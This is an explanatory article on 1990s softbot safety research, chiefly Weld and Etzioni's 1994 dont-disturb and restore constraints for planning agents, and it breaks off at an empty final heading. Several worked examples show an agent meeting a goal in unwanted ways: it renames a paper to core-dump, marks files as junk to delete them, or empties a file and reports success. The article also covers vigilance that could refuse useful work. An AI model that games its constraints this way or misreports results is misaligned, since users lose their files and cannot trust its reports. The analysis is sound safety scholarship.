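# Safety concerns about autonomous software agents in 1990s AI research

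## What software agents were in the early 1990s, and how they could do harm

A software agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction from its user. In the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to build such programs for ordinary operating systems and the early Internet, and some of them worried about what their programs might break. Two of them, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, proposed in 1994 that an agent should be given conditions it must never violate. A few years later, Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on automated ways to check that an agent still behaved acceptably after learning something new.

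Other writers of the time discussed existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. They also discussed an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which machines able to design better machines rapidly surpass human intelligence. This writing developed with little contact with the work on agents, where concern began with the much smaller harm of deleted files.

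### Softbots

The Washington project began in 1991, and its members named their programs softbots, short for software robots. A softbot operates entirely within a computer system or network. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes the project's first complete softbot, Rodney, which worked in the Unix operating system. Rodney made changes with commands such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file, and `compress`, which shrinks one. It gathered information with commands such as `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. The team had written descriptions of more than forty Unix commands for Rodney to use in planning. A user could ask it to display any new bulletin-board message containing the word "bicycle", to keep every file in a shared directory readable by the group, or to compress, at midnight, all files above ten megabytes that nobody had modified for over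 a week.

Its successor, the Internet Softbot, could also fetch files from distant machines, send mail and query directory services. In both programs, the user states what should happen and the program works out the commands. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, give the example of finding a researcher's e-mail address. A service named netfind can supply the address, but only to someone who already has the person's institution or city. The softbot's description of netfind includes that requirement, so the program first searches bibliographic databases, which the user never mentioned, for a technical report by the researcher. It then takes the institution from the report and passes it to netfind.

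A shell script, a file of commands that run in an order fixed in advance, could do the same job only if its author had foreseen it. When a server is down or a file has moved, the script fails unless the programmer wrote a branch for that case. The softbot puts together a new sequence of commands for each request, and when one step fails it backtracks and tries another route. Etzioni and Weld wrote that one softbot was worth "a thousand shell scripts".

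The comparison with physical robots was partly a dispute about research method. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had argued that AI research should rest on mobile robots. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that operating systems and databases are real environments too, that experiments in them cost far less, and that they spare the researcher from having to deal with perception and movement. Etzioni explained in University of Washington Magazine's *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter* that a softbot, for example, never has to recognise a chair. But because these environments are real, a softbot can do real damage in them, including to people's files.

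*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, by Maes at the MIT Media Laboratory, describes how a traditional AI system, such as one for medical diagnosis, received a problem in symbolic form from a human operator and returned an answer, which the operator then had to carry out. An agent senses and changes its surroundings directly, which removes the operator, the person most likely to balk at a foolish answer. Maes favoured a design with much less central planning than Washington's softbots, but her contrast between traditional systems and agents applies to them too.

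In another of Etzioni and Weld's examples, a user asks the softbot to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The request doesn't specify which Mitchell, whether the memos are confidential, or what to do if he is out of town. The softbot runs a command that lists the Mitchells at CMU and, if it finds several, prompts the user to choose. Had the user left out "at CMU", a naive program might have searched the entire Internet for Mitchells, so the softbot estimates the resources a search would need before starting it and asks the user a question when the estimate is high. Its designers treated every request as a hint about what the user wanted, never as a full specification. This makes the interface pleasant to use, but it also lets the program decide much of what actually happens.

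Software agents in the early 1990s had modest abilities. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, admit that their softbot rarely ran for more than a few days without a reboot. The Rodney report lists abilities that should distinguish softbots from scripts and computer viruses, including learning, understanding natural language and copying themselves to another machine, but notes that existing programs had only a small fraction of them. By 1995, Etzioni and Weld saw no reason for their softbot to move between machines, and thought that mobility might endanger the confidentiality of its users' goals.

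### How a planner finds its commands

Softbots chose their commands by planning. A classical planner takes a description of the starting state, a goal and a list of available actions, and finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Classical planning relies on the simplifying assumptions that the program has complete and correct information about the starting state, that every action has predictable effects, and that only the program's own actions change the world.

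Suppose a disk is full. A folder named *scratch* holds a lot of junk and one file that matters, `paper.tex`, which has no copy on tape. The planner has three actions. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the action can run, and effects, which are true afterwards.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a file | The file exists | A copy of the file is on tape |
| Move a file out of *scratch* | The file exists and is in *scratch* | The file is no longer in *scratch* |
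| Empty *scratch* | None | The disk has room; and if a file is in *scratch*, that file no longer exists |

The second half of the last entry is a conditional effect, which means that whether it occurs depends on the state of the world just before the action.

Now the user asks for room on the disk and for `paper.tex` to be on tape. The planner works backward from these two goals. Emptying *scratch* would achieve the first and archiving `paper.tex` the second, so the planner adds both actions to the plan. Archiving has the precondition that `paper.tex` exists, which becomes a subgoal, a condition the plan must satisfy on the way to the main goal. The starting state already satisfies it. The planner records this dependency as a causal link from the starting state, which provides the condition, to the archiving step, which needs it.

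Nothing yet fixes the order of the two steps. If the emptying step came first, the file would be gone before the archiving step could copy it. The planner detects this by comparing the effects of each step with the recorded links. It finds a threat wherever a step's effect would make a linked condition false and the step could fall between the two ends of the link.

The planner can respond by changing the order of the steps. It cannot empty *scratch* before the link starts, because the link begins at the starting state, but it can do so after the archiving step. Because the harmful effect is conditional, the planner can also add the subgoal that `paper.tex` must not be in *scratch* when it is emptied, and satisfy it by moving the file out first. Planning researchers called this tactic confrontation, and Weld and Etzioni used it in their 1994 proposal.

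A planner is sound if every plan it produces achieves the goal, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Etzioni and Weld claim both properties for modern planning algorithms, "modulo certain explicit assumptions". A real Unix network constantly violates those assumptions, because no program has a list of every file on every machine and other people keep renaming and deleting files. Etzioni and colleagues therefore allowed statements to be unknown as well as true or false, and let Rodney run some commands during planning to gather information. They acknowledge that these changes invalidated the formal guarantees of the algorithm they started from.

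It also made an odd kind of failure possible. A core dump is a file that a crashed program leaves on the disk, and people usually look for it in order to delete it. If a user gives Rodney the goal of finding a file named `core-dump`, and the planner treats this like any other goal, it may rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. That satisfies the goal, and the user's next command may well be to delete the file. To prevent this, the team added a special kind of goal, `find-out`, which the planner must satisfy without changing the fact in question. They added another, `hands-off`, which forbids the plan to alter a stated condition, and their example of its use is to stop Rodney from deleting any files. These were features of a planning language, and the team did not present them as a general theory of safe agents. But the core-dump example is a small case of a broader problem, in which a program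 meets the stated condition in a way no user would have accepted.

### Finite-state plans and model checking

The plan for `paper.tex` runs once and stops. Many agents have to run indefinitely, and a finite-state plan often suits them better. It has a fixed number of states, and rules that give the action to take and the next state for each state and observation. A plan for watching a printer might have two states, waiting and reporting. The agent stays in the waiting state while the printer works. When the paper runs out, the agent enters the reporting state, sends the user a message, and goes back to waiting. Although such a plan can run forever, there are only finitely many states to examine.

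Model checking automatically examines all the behaviours an agent's plan allows. The checking program takes a finite model of the agent and its surroundings, along with a property, which in this field means a precise statement about all those behaviours, such as that the agent never deletes a file which has no copy on tape. It then searches every state the model can reach. If some path leads to a violation, the program can print that path for an engineer to study. If none does, the property holds in the model however long the agent runs. The result depends on the quality of the model, so the search will miss any way of deleting files that the engineer left out. The result also applies only to the plan as it was when checked, so an agent that changes its plan by learning may need checking again.

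### Asimov's laws as shorthand

When AI researchers of the 1990s wanted a quick way to say that a machine should do no harm, they reached for Isaac Asimov. The science-fiction writer had formulated three laws of robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in print in the story "Runaround", which came out in 1942. They run, in substance:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
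2. It must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence, so far as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

Asimov's laws are unworkable as a specification for a real machine, and were never meant as one. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, calls them primarily a literary device. Asimov was glad of their ambiguity because it kept supplying him with plots. To follow the first law, a robot has to determine what counts as harm, who counts as human, and often how much risk is tolerable, since almost anything it does may carry some risk to somebody. Ordinary words can also cause problems. In one of the stories, a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot pulls with a robot's strength and bends the bar, which ruins the control mechanism of an experiment.

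Yet Clarke observes that Asimov's three laws were so well known among practising roboticists and software developers that they influenced the field, if only subconsciously. The laws also contain one idea that an engineer can use, the ranking of avoiding harm above obedience. Weld and Etzioni (1994) take this ranking from the laws, which they print at the head of *The First Law of Robotics*. They say in a footnote that "The First Law of Agenthood" might have been a better title, since robotics had by then come to deal mainly with movement and low-level control, but they kept "Robotics" as a tribute to Asimov.

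### Obedience and damage

Weld and Etzioni illustrate the need for such a ranking with two imagined cases. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so, but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX documents that nobody had backed up to tape.

Both machines worked properly and received their instructions correctly. The second case is easy to reproduce with the full disk described earlier. If the user asks only for room on the disk and doesn't mention tape, the planner returns a plan with one step, emptying *scratch*, which deletes `paper.tex`. This plan meets the standard of soundness. Threat detection doesn't flag the deletion because it protects only the conditions that some step of the plan relies on, and no step in this plan relies on `paper.tex`.

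Etzioni and Weld say the greatest danger comes from the softbot's ability to plan. Many plans may reach the same goal, and a sound planner may return any of them. Each plan has its own side effects, which are changes that are neither part of the goal nor ruled out by it. They compare the softbot to a table saw, which can slice through a tendon as well as a board. The comparison slightly understates the softbot's danger, because the user of a saw chooses where to cut.

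A user could protect the paper by asking the softbot to "make room on the disk, and keep my paper." But the user would also have to mention the mail, the data from last year's experiment, and the files of everyone else who shared the machine. A user who had to list all of this before each request might as well type the commands by hand. Nothing in the softbot's goal or its descriptions of actions implied that it should leave the only copy of a paper alone, as a human assistant would without being told. After deleting the paper, the softbot would have recorded the goal as achieved.

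## The 1994 proposal: conditions an agent may never violate

A user can't list every file worth keeping each time they ask an agent for disk space. Weld and Etzioni proposed writing the protections down once, as logical conditions that apply to every later request. The planner would check each action against these conditions before adding it to a plan, and the agent would refuse the request if no acceptable plan remained.

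Weld and Etzioni presented the proposal in Seattle at the 1994 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which ran from July 31 to August 4 according to AAAI's *Program & Exhibit Guide* (1994). Most of their six-page paper concerns planning algorithms, but they described its main contribution as a "call to arms". They argued that before anyone released autonomous agents into real environments, researchers needed a credible and computationally tractable way to make them obey Asimov's first law, and that society would reject the agents without one. They offered their own constraints to illustrate the technical problems that any definition of harm would raise, and didn't claim to have found the right definition.

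### Four questions about harm

Weld and Etzioni use the robot that litters the highway and the softbot that deletes LaTeX files to argue that some ways of carrying out an order are worse than others, and that sometimes an agent should not carry out the order at all. The robot's damage can be undone by driving the steamroller away and scrubbing off the oil, but deleting the only copy of a file is permanent. The paper has a constraint for each kind of damage: `dont-disturb` covers conditions that must not fail even briefly, and the weaker `restore` covers conditions that only have to hold again when the plan ends. The pothole example fits `restore` imperfectly, since an oil slick on a busy highway can kill a driver before the robot finishes the job.

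They organise the paper around four questions:

1. How should one turn the rich but informal notion of harm into a formal one?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should an agent do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should an agent prevent a person from harming herself?

The 1994 proposal defines harm through two constraints, `dont-disturb` and `restore`. To keep the computation manageable, it extends the threat detection that planners already used. It resolves conflicts by a fixed ranking, with `dont-disturb` first, the user's goal second and `restore` third. It only sketches a possible extension for protecting people from themselves.

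Programs that refused requests already existed. The UNIX Consultant, a Berkeley system that answered beginners' questions about Unix, would not answer queries such as how to crash the system, as Etzioni and colleagues mention in a footnote. Because the Consultant never ran commands, it could refuse by recognising a bad question. A softbot might choose a harmful action to meet an innocent request, so it has to check the actions themselves. Weld and Etzioni also credit Luria's 1988 Berkeley dissertation, which discussed a forerunner of `dont-disturb` under the heading of "goal conflict".

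### The approaches they rejected

An obvious way to make an agent take side effects into account is to give it a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world from better to worse. The agent could then rank a state with free disk space and the paper intact above one with free disk space and no paper. Several researchers, including Etzioni, were trying to make this practical at the time, but it turns planning into optimisation. An ordinary planner stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, while an agent looking for the best plan may, in the worst case, have to examine all of them. If a disk holds only thirty files that the softbot could delete, it has more than a billion sets of files to choose from.

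Weld and Etzioni chose a satisficing approach, in which the agent accepts any plan that achieves the goal and respects its constraints. They admit that their constraints are less expressive than a utility function. A utility function can assign a small penalty to losing an old draft and a huge one to losing a thesis, and weigh both against the need for disk space. A `dont-disturb` constraint that covers both files forbids losing either.

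Weld and Etzioni also considered temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is true at different times. A designer could use it to specify that no file ever disappears without a copy, and then require the agent to prove that each action is harmless before taking it. They found this approach elegant but computationally intractable. Some planners could already handle goals about stretches of time, including ZENO, which Scott Penberthy and Weld built and described in a paper at the same conference. Weld and Etzioni judged such planners too inefficient for their purpose.

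Another school of researchers built reactive agents, which respond directly to what they sense, without planning. A careful engineer might design an agent's responses so that it never did any damage, but would have to repeat the work for every goal, and a general-purpose agent has many. People also disagree about what counts as harm. One user may regard month-old drafts as clutter and another as an archive, so the engineer would have to rebuild the agent for each user.

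Most research on "plan quality", which also seemed relevant, aimed to achieve goals with fewer actions by having one action serve several purposes. But a short plan can still be destructive, as when an agent empties *scratch* in a single step.

Weld and Etzioni restricted what anyone could tell the agent about harm. They compared this to a common trade-off in AI, in which researchers limit the language a program uses to store knowledge so that it can draw conclusions quickly. The agent would have a crude definition of harm, but it could check that definition at every step of planning.

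### What `dont-disturb` requires

The main example in the paper is a constraint against deleting files that nobody has backed up:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The symbol ∨ means "or". The expression `isa(f, file)` is true while *f* is a file and becomes false when someone deletes it. The variable *f* stands for any object, so this line covers `paper.tex`, last year's data and everything else on the disk. The agent must not bring about a state in which any of these is neither on tape nor still a file.

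A `dont-disturb` constraint applies to every request, whereas Rodney's `hands-off` goals must be repeated each time. The constraint can also contain an "or", which lets it permit harmless deletions, such as removing a file that is already on tape.

For the formal definition, let *C* be the condition, and let θ (theta) be a choice of particular objects for its variables, so that *C*θ is one instance of the condition, such as the instance about `paper.tex`. Let *w*₀ be the description of the world at the start, and let *w*ⱼ be its description after the *j*-th action of a plan with *n* actions. The plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every θ and for every *j* from 1 to *n*:

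if *w*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *w*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on its right follows from the description on its left. The formula requires every instance of the condition that is true at the start to remain true after each action. Planners often leave the order of some steps open, in which case every order the plan allows must meet this requirement.

The words "after each action" make the constraint strict. A plan that deletes `paper.tex` and then fetches another copy from a distant machine violates the constraint, because the condition is false between the two steps. This strictness protects the user from being left without the file if the network goes down after the deletion.

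The "if" clause exempts any instance that was already false at the start. Weld and Etzioni illustrate this with a rule that nobody should be able to read Gore's files. Under `dont-disturb`, the agent must not make any of Gore's files readable, but if his `.plan` file is already readable, the agent can leave it that way. The exemption is sensible here because Unix users wrote `.plan` files for others to read.

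Other researchers had proposed constraints that require a condition to be true throughout some period. An agent under such a constraint would have to protect the `.plan` file before it did anything else, and it would violate the constraint from the start because of something it hadn't done.

The exemption also removes the harder problem of detecting constraints that conflict. Suppose one person requires that everyone can read every file in a shared directory, and another requires that nobody can read Gore's files. If Gore keeps a file in the shared directory, no state of the world satisfies both rules. A designer would want to find such conflicts before running the agent. But for ordinary constraints in this kind of logic, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether the constraints conflict.

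A set of `dont-disturb` constraints, by contrast, can never clash, because an agent that does nothing makes no condition false and so satisfies all of them. In the example, if the shared file is readable at the start, the rule about the directory requires the agent to keep it readable, and the rule about Gore does not apply. If the file starts out unreadable, only the rule about Gore applies, and the agent must keep it unreadable. Either way, the agent leaves the file's setting unchanged.

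Weld and Etzioni point out that even `dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x))` is legal, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They read it as an order never to change whether *P* is true of anything. This reading treats the two halves as separate constraints, one keeping *P* true of everything it is already true of and the other keeping it false of everything else. Applied to the whole sentence instead, the definition would require nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start.

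Consistency is a modest guarantee, however, because consistent constraints may still leave the agent with no useful plan for any request if a person writes enough of them. The guarantee also depends on counting inaction as safe, so `dont-disturb` omits the half of Asimov's first law that forbids a robot to let someone come to harm.

The definition also allows the agent to delete files it creates during a plan without archiving them. Such a file was on neither tape nor disk at the start, so the condition was false for it then. This works well enough for temporary files. The exemption ends when the user makes another request, because the starting point is the state of the world when the agent receives a command, and by then the file exists. The paper informally summarizes the constraint as a ban on any action that makes the condition false. That wording would protect the new file immediately,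 so the formal definition is slightly more permissive.

### How the planner checks an action

Weld and Etzioni's algorithm extends threat detection so that the planner checks each new action against the `dont-disturb` constraints as well as the plan's causal links. Reordering the steps resolves many ordinary threats, but it can't resolve a conflict with one of these constraints, because each constraint applies throughout the plan.

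The check depends on complete descriptions of the actions. Weld and Etzioni keep the assumptions of classical planning and do without general rules for inferring indirect changes, such as a rule that deleting a directory deletes its contents. The person who describes an action must therefore list every change it makes. If a change is missing, the planner cannot compare it with the constraint, and any harm it causes goes unnoticed. Later work considers programs that learn their descriptions of actions instead of receiving them from a programmer, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that this may increase the risk of side effects.

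When the planner is about to add an action, it takes each effect *E* of the action and each constraint *C*, and computes a function called `violation(E, C)`. The result can take several forms:

- False means that this effect cannot break this constraint. Copying a file to tape gives this result for the backup constraint.
- True means that the effect always breaks the constraint. If the constraint were simply `dont-disturb(isa(f, file))`, deleting any file would give this result.
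- Otherwise the result is a logical expression for the circumstances in which the effect breaks the constraint. If an effect makes *P* false and the constraint protects "*P* or *Q*", the result is ¬*Q*, because the constraint fails only if *Q* is false too.

If the result is anything other than false, the planner must make one of four repairs before it can go on.

The planner can disavow the problem if the effect was already true at the start. For example, if an action removes a file named `old.tex` but no such file existed, the planner may add the action.

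If a harmful effect is conditional, the agent can prevent it by making sure the condition isn't met. For example, it can move `paper.tex` out of *scratch* before emptying the folder.

The planner can also evade the problem by letting the effect occur while making sure that it breaks no constraint. This repair requires a constraint with an "or" in it, such as "*P* or *Q*". If the action makes *P* false, the planner arranges for *Q* to be true afterward. It does this with goal regression, a standard technique for working out what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it.

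If none of these repairs works, the planner must refuse to add the action. It then backtracks and looks for another way to achieve the same subgoal. The agent turns down the user's request only when no acceptable plan is left.

The rule for disavowing has a gap that Weld and Etzioni do not discuss. Suppose a file is on tape but no longer on the disk when the plan begins. The plan might copy the file back to the disk, erase the tape, and then delete the disk copy. Erasing the tape passes the check because the file is on the disk at that point. The final deletion also passes if the planner applies the disavow rule as written, because the file was not on the disk at the start. No copy survives, although the condition was true when the plan began. To close the gap, the planner would have to check whether earlier steps had changed the situation.

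### Saving `paper.tex`

In the paper's worked example, the agent must reduce disk use without violating the backup constraint. The planner considers adding the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file and so has the effect ¬`isa(paper.tex, file)`. The constraint protects the condition that a file is on tape or still a file, so the `violation` function returns ¬`written.to.tape(paper.tex)`, meaning that the deletion breaks the constraint if the paper is not on tape.

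The planner can't disavow the effect, because `paper.tex` exists at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because `rm` deletes the file in all circumstances, so there are none to avoid. It can only evade the effect or refuse.

To evade, the planner must ensure that `paper.tex` is on tape after the deletion. Because the `rm` command has no effect on the tape, goal regression shows that the file must be on tape before the deletion. The planner makes this a new subgoal and satisfies it by adding a step before `rm` that archives the file. The table shows the condition at each step of the finished plan.

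| Moment | On tape? | Still a file? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Yes | True |
| After archiving `paper.tex` | Yes | Yes | True |
| After `rm paper.tex` | Yes | No | True |

Without the archiving step, both answers would be "no" after the deletion, and the condition would have gone from true to false.

If the tape drive is broken, the planner can't achieve the new subgoal, so it does not add `rm paper.tex` and looks for another way to free space. It might delete a file that is already on tape. If there is no other way to make room, the softbot refuses the user's request, because `dont-disturb` ranks above a direct order.

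The user in this example never mentions `paper.tex` or any other file. As the proposal's designers hoped, a single line written in advance still protects `paper.tex`, along with files the user has forgotten and files that belong to other people.

But the constraint also covers files that nobody wants. Before the softbot empties the *scratch* folder, it must archive or move out every piece of junk that has no copy on tape. Whoever wrote the constraint could add a third alternative, so that it protects the condition "on tape, or still a file, or junk", but would then have to make sure that the softbot had no command for marking files as junk. Otherwise the planner could get around the constraint by marking `paper.tex` as junk and then deleting it. It would do this for the same reason that it archives the paper, because it treats each alternative as an acceptable way to satisfy the constraint.

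### What the check costs

Weld and Etzioni calculate that each call to `violation` takes O(*ec*) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to *e* times *c*. Here *e* is the number of separate facts that the action's effects make true or false, and *c* is the length of the constraint once it is rewritten in a standard form, as "or" clauses joined by "and". The backup constraint has a length of two, so the planner needs about ten comparisons for an action with five effects. With several constraints, it repeats the work for each one, which is still trivial for a 1994 computer.

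Most repairs also take little computation. Refusing an action takes a fixed amount of time. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the description of the starting state, and confronting takes time proportional to the length of the condition that triggers the effect. Evading takes as long as the goal regression it requires.

These figures measure the computation needed to add one action. The total computation for planning also depends on how many partial plans the planner examines before it finds one that works, which Weld and Etzioni say is harder to estimate. Refusing removes an option, so there are fewer plans to search. Confronting and evading don't change the number of options but can add subgoals, which take further work to achieve.

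Refusing unsafe actions could make the planner's search faster or slower. Suppose a planner has three options at each choice and finds a plan after eight choices. It may have to examine 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. If refusals cut the options to two and a safe plan is still eight choices away, it has to examine at most 2⁸, or 256. But if the nearest safe plan is fourteen choices away, the maximum rises to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their constraints could force a much deeper search and that the planner might fail to halt. Their claim to detect potential harm in polynomial time, which in practice means quickly, therefore applies to the check on each action, not to the search for a safe plan.

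The planner can also miss a safe plan when it has not yet decided which object an action will affect, such as when it has settled on deleting a file but has not picked one. The `violation` function may then return a condition that is stricter than necessary. Weld and Etzioni accept this loss of completeness because they believe an exact answer could take exponential time in the worst case. The plans that the planner does produce still achieve the goal and respect the constraints.

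Etzioni and Weld describe the safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented" in their article on the Internet Softbot, which appeared the same summer as the proposal. They report no measurements of how often a working softbot would have to refuse requests or how much its planning would slow down.

### Emptying a file without deleting it

The definition guarantees only that the agent will respect the condition as written, which may differ from what its writer cares about. In an example not taken from the paper, a Unix user can copy an empty file over `paper.tex`. The file keeps its name and its place in the directory, but its text is gone and the disk has more room.

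Suppose the softbot's list of actions includes this one and describes its effects accurately. The planner checks the action against the backup constraint. Because `paper.tex` is a file both before and after the action, `violation` returns false and no repair is needed. The softbot empties the paper without violating its constraint and reports that disk use has fallen below 90 per cent.

The constraint may even make this outcome more likely. If the tape drive is broken, the constraint rules out deleting `paper.tex`, so the planner backtracks and looks for other ways to make room, such as emptying the file. This is ordinary search through the remaining actions, including any harmful ones that the constraint fails to cover.

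A more careful constraint could protect the contents of files instead of their existence. For every file *f* and text *t*, it would require that if *f* contains *t* at the start, *f* must keep containing *t* unless *t* is on tape. This blocks both deleting and emptying the paper. It also blocks a lot of ordinary work, because any edit changes what a file contains. A softbot asked to correct one spelling mistake in `paper.tex` would first have to archive the old version, and if the tape drive were broken, it could not make the correction.

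## The 1994 proposal: cleaning up, protecting people from themselves, and its limits

Many conditions don't need the strict protection of `dont-disturb`, which forbids violating a condition even briefly. For example, a softbot may have to uncompress a file to print it, and few users would mind as long as it compressed the file again afterward.

For such cases Weld and Etzioni introduced `restore`, which applies only to the state of the world when the plan ends. They call an agent safe if it is guaranteed to respect every `dont-disturb` constraint, and tidy if it is guaranteed to respect every `restore` constraint. A tidy household robot would hang up phones, close drawers and put utensils back. For a softbot they give the example

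`restore(compressed(f))`

which tells the agent to recompress any file it has uncompressed on the way to its goal.

### What `restore` requires

Let *G* be the user's goal and *w*ₙ the description of the world after the last action. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the definition of `dont-disturb`. A plan satisfies `restore(C)` with respect to *G* if, for every θ:

if *w*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *w*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ.

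The starting point is again the moment when the softbot receives the command, so it need not compress files that somebody else left uncompressed. The last clause exempts changes the user asked for. If a user tells the softbot to uncompress `thesis.ps`, the goal requires the file to be uncompressed at the end. Without the exemption, the softbot could satisfy the constraint only by compressing the file again.

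The user's goal ranks above `restore`, and `dont-disturb` ranks above both, so the agent may not tidy up by doing something unsafe.

Weld and Etzioni's explanation of this ranking covers more cases than their formula does. They say the agent should obey a command even if the only way to carry it out would leave one file uncompressed. But a request to print a file implies nothing about compression, so if the `compress` command is broken, a plan that prints `thesis.ps` and leaves it uncompressed still violates the constraint as they define it. The agent prints the file anyway because their algorithm abandons any clean-up it cannot complete.

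The size of a mess also has no effect on the ranking. If the construction robot fills the pothole and the steamroller then breaks down, the robot can leave the steamroller on the highway and still have done its job. The designer could move "the highway is clear" up to `dont-disturb`, but then the robot could never drive the steamroller onto the road. Weld and Etzioni list such trade-offs among their open questions, and ask whether an agent could handle them without the heavy computation that decision theory requires.

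### Planning first, cleaning up second

In the algorithm's first phase, the planner looks for a safe plan that achieves the user's goal, without considering tidiness. In the second, it goes through the plan's actions and adds whatever clean-up they require.

Suppose the user asks for a printout of `thesis.ps`, which is compressed. Phase one produces two steps, uncompressing the file and printing it. Phase two checks the effects of both steps against the `restore` constraints, using the same `violation` function that the planner uses for safety. Printing violates none of them, but uncompressing makes `compressed(thesis.ps)` false. Since this condition was true at the start, the planner adds it as a new goal, which the `compress` command achieves. Running `compress` before the printing step would send the printer a compressed file, so ordinary threat detection places it after printing, and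 the finished plan is to uncompress, print and compress.

If a single action affects many objects, as when a command uncompresses a whole directory, the planner adds a separate clean-up goal for each file that was compressed at the start.

Clean-up actions can create new messes. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore tests every clean-up action as well, and can respond by sweeping the floor or by catching the crumbs as they fall. When it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next one, and it never refuses the user's request because of a mess.

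### Messes that nothing can undo

Because phase one doesn't take tidiness into account, it can commit the agent to a plan that phase two cannot repair. Weld and Etzioni describe an abstract case in which two actions would each achieve the goal safely, but one makes a mess that no other action can clean up, and phase one happens to select it. On a Unix machine, the softbot might print `thesis.ps` by uncompressing it on the disk, or by using `zcat`, a command that writes out the uncompressed text without changing the file. If `compress` is broken, only the first method leaves a mess. Phase one has no rule that favors `zcat`, and phase two doesn't revise the choice.

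The planner could go back and revise phase one whenever phase two failed. Weld and Etzioni point out that this might force it to search through every possible way of achieving the goal, which they had hoped to avoid by rejecting utility functions.

They found it remarkable that the failure had not come up in the cases they investigated. They mention a softbot that searches old mail files for a message and then recompresses them, but they don't say how many cases they looked at. The paper reports no experiment, but it gives two reasons why the failure should be rare.

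One is that most actions are reversible. The `uncompress` command has an exact inverse, and a few actions will clean up most messes in a kitchen. People have also made many environments easy to keep tidy, for instance by installing dishwashers or writing reversible commands. Here Weld and Etzioni draw on *The stabilization of environments* (Hammond, Converse and Grass, 1995), which they had seen before publication. They cite it for a brief discussion of "clean up plans", a precursor of `restore`. That line of work had a different motive. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) argue that an agent which stays in one place for a long time can create regularities there, not just discover them, and so make its own later actions easier to plan. A robot cook built on this idea puts the knife back in the drawer because it will need the knife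 tomorrow, whereas Weld and Etzioni wanted the knife put back for the sake of whoever else uses the kitchen.

The other reason is Weld and Etzioni's conjecture that most clean-up goals are "trivially serializable", which means that the planner can achieve them one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier progress. The main goal has to come first, since compressing the file before printing it would be useless. After that, the softbot can recompress the January and February mail in either order.

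If both conditions hold, the algorithm produces tidy plans, and the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. If a clean-up goal is impossible, the planner may never halt, because it drops a goal only after trying every way to achieve it, and there may be infinitely many. A time limit would be an easy remedy in practice, though the paper doesn't suggest one.

The argument from reversibility is plausible for compressed files and messy kitchens, but it is much less help with the actions a user has most reason to fear. Deleting the only copy of a file cannot be undone, and neither can sending an e-mail to the wrong person, which the Internet Softbot could do. `restore` offers no protection against these actions, so the user is protected only if somebody has written a suitable `dont-disturb` constraint.

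### Breaking as few eggs as possible

Some tasks legitimately require irreversible changes. As Weld and Etzioni note, making an omelet requires breaking eggs, but it matters how many. A `dont-disturb` constraint on eggs would prevent the agent from making the omelet, and a `restore` constraint would require it to make the broken eggs whole again.

They therefore suggest a third constraint, `min-consume`, which would mark a resource as valuable and require the agent to achieve its goal with as little of it as possible. They count squandering resources as a kind of harm and call an agent that avoids it thrifty. But to find the thriftiest plan, the agent may have to examine every plan that works. This turns planning back into optimisation, a problem they leave to future work that would draw on earlier research on scheduling and deadlines. Marking two resources creates another difficulty, which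 they do not raise. If one plan uses less paper and another uses less time on the network, "as little as possible" doesn't determine which is better. Somebody has to decide how much paper a minute of network time is worth, which is the sort of judgement a utility function expresses.

### Vigilance

All three constraints govern the agent's own actions and leave out the half of Asimov's first law about inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant when it prevents a human from harming herself, and note that many computers already had a primitive form of vigilance in messages such as "Do you *really* want to delete all your files?"

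The 1994 paper goes further by proposing that each constraint include the name of an agent. If the name is `self`, the constraint means what it did before. If it is `Sam`, the softbot must clean up after Sam or try to stop Sam from doing something unsafe. If it is `everyone`, the softbot has the same duties toward all users and programs.

Weld and Etzioni raise three objections to their own suggestion. First, the softbot doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy away something they want. It also can't easily tell when a person has finished, so it might recompress Sam's files while he is still reading them. Second, users would probably find vigilance extremely annoying. Third, the softbot has incomplete information. In a complicated world, there may always be some danger it hasn't noticed yet, so it might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for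 danger.

Vigilance would also remove the proposal's guarantee that constraints never conflict, because an agent could no longer satisfy them all by doing nothing. Suppose the softbot must stop Sam from deleting any file that has no copy on tape, and Sam is about to delete `paper.tex`. If the tape drive is broken, the softbot might have to take away Sam's write access to the directory. If another constraint requires that Sam keep his access, the softbot will violate one of the two constraints whether or not it acts.

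### What the guarantees rest on

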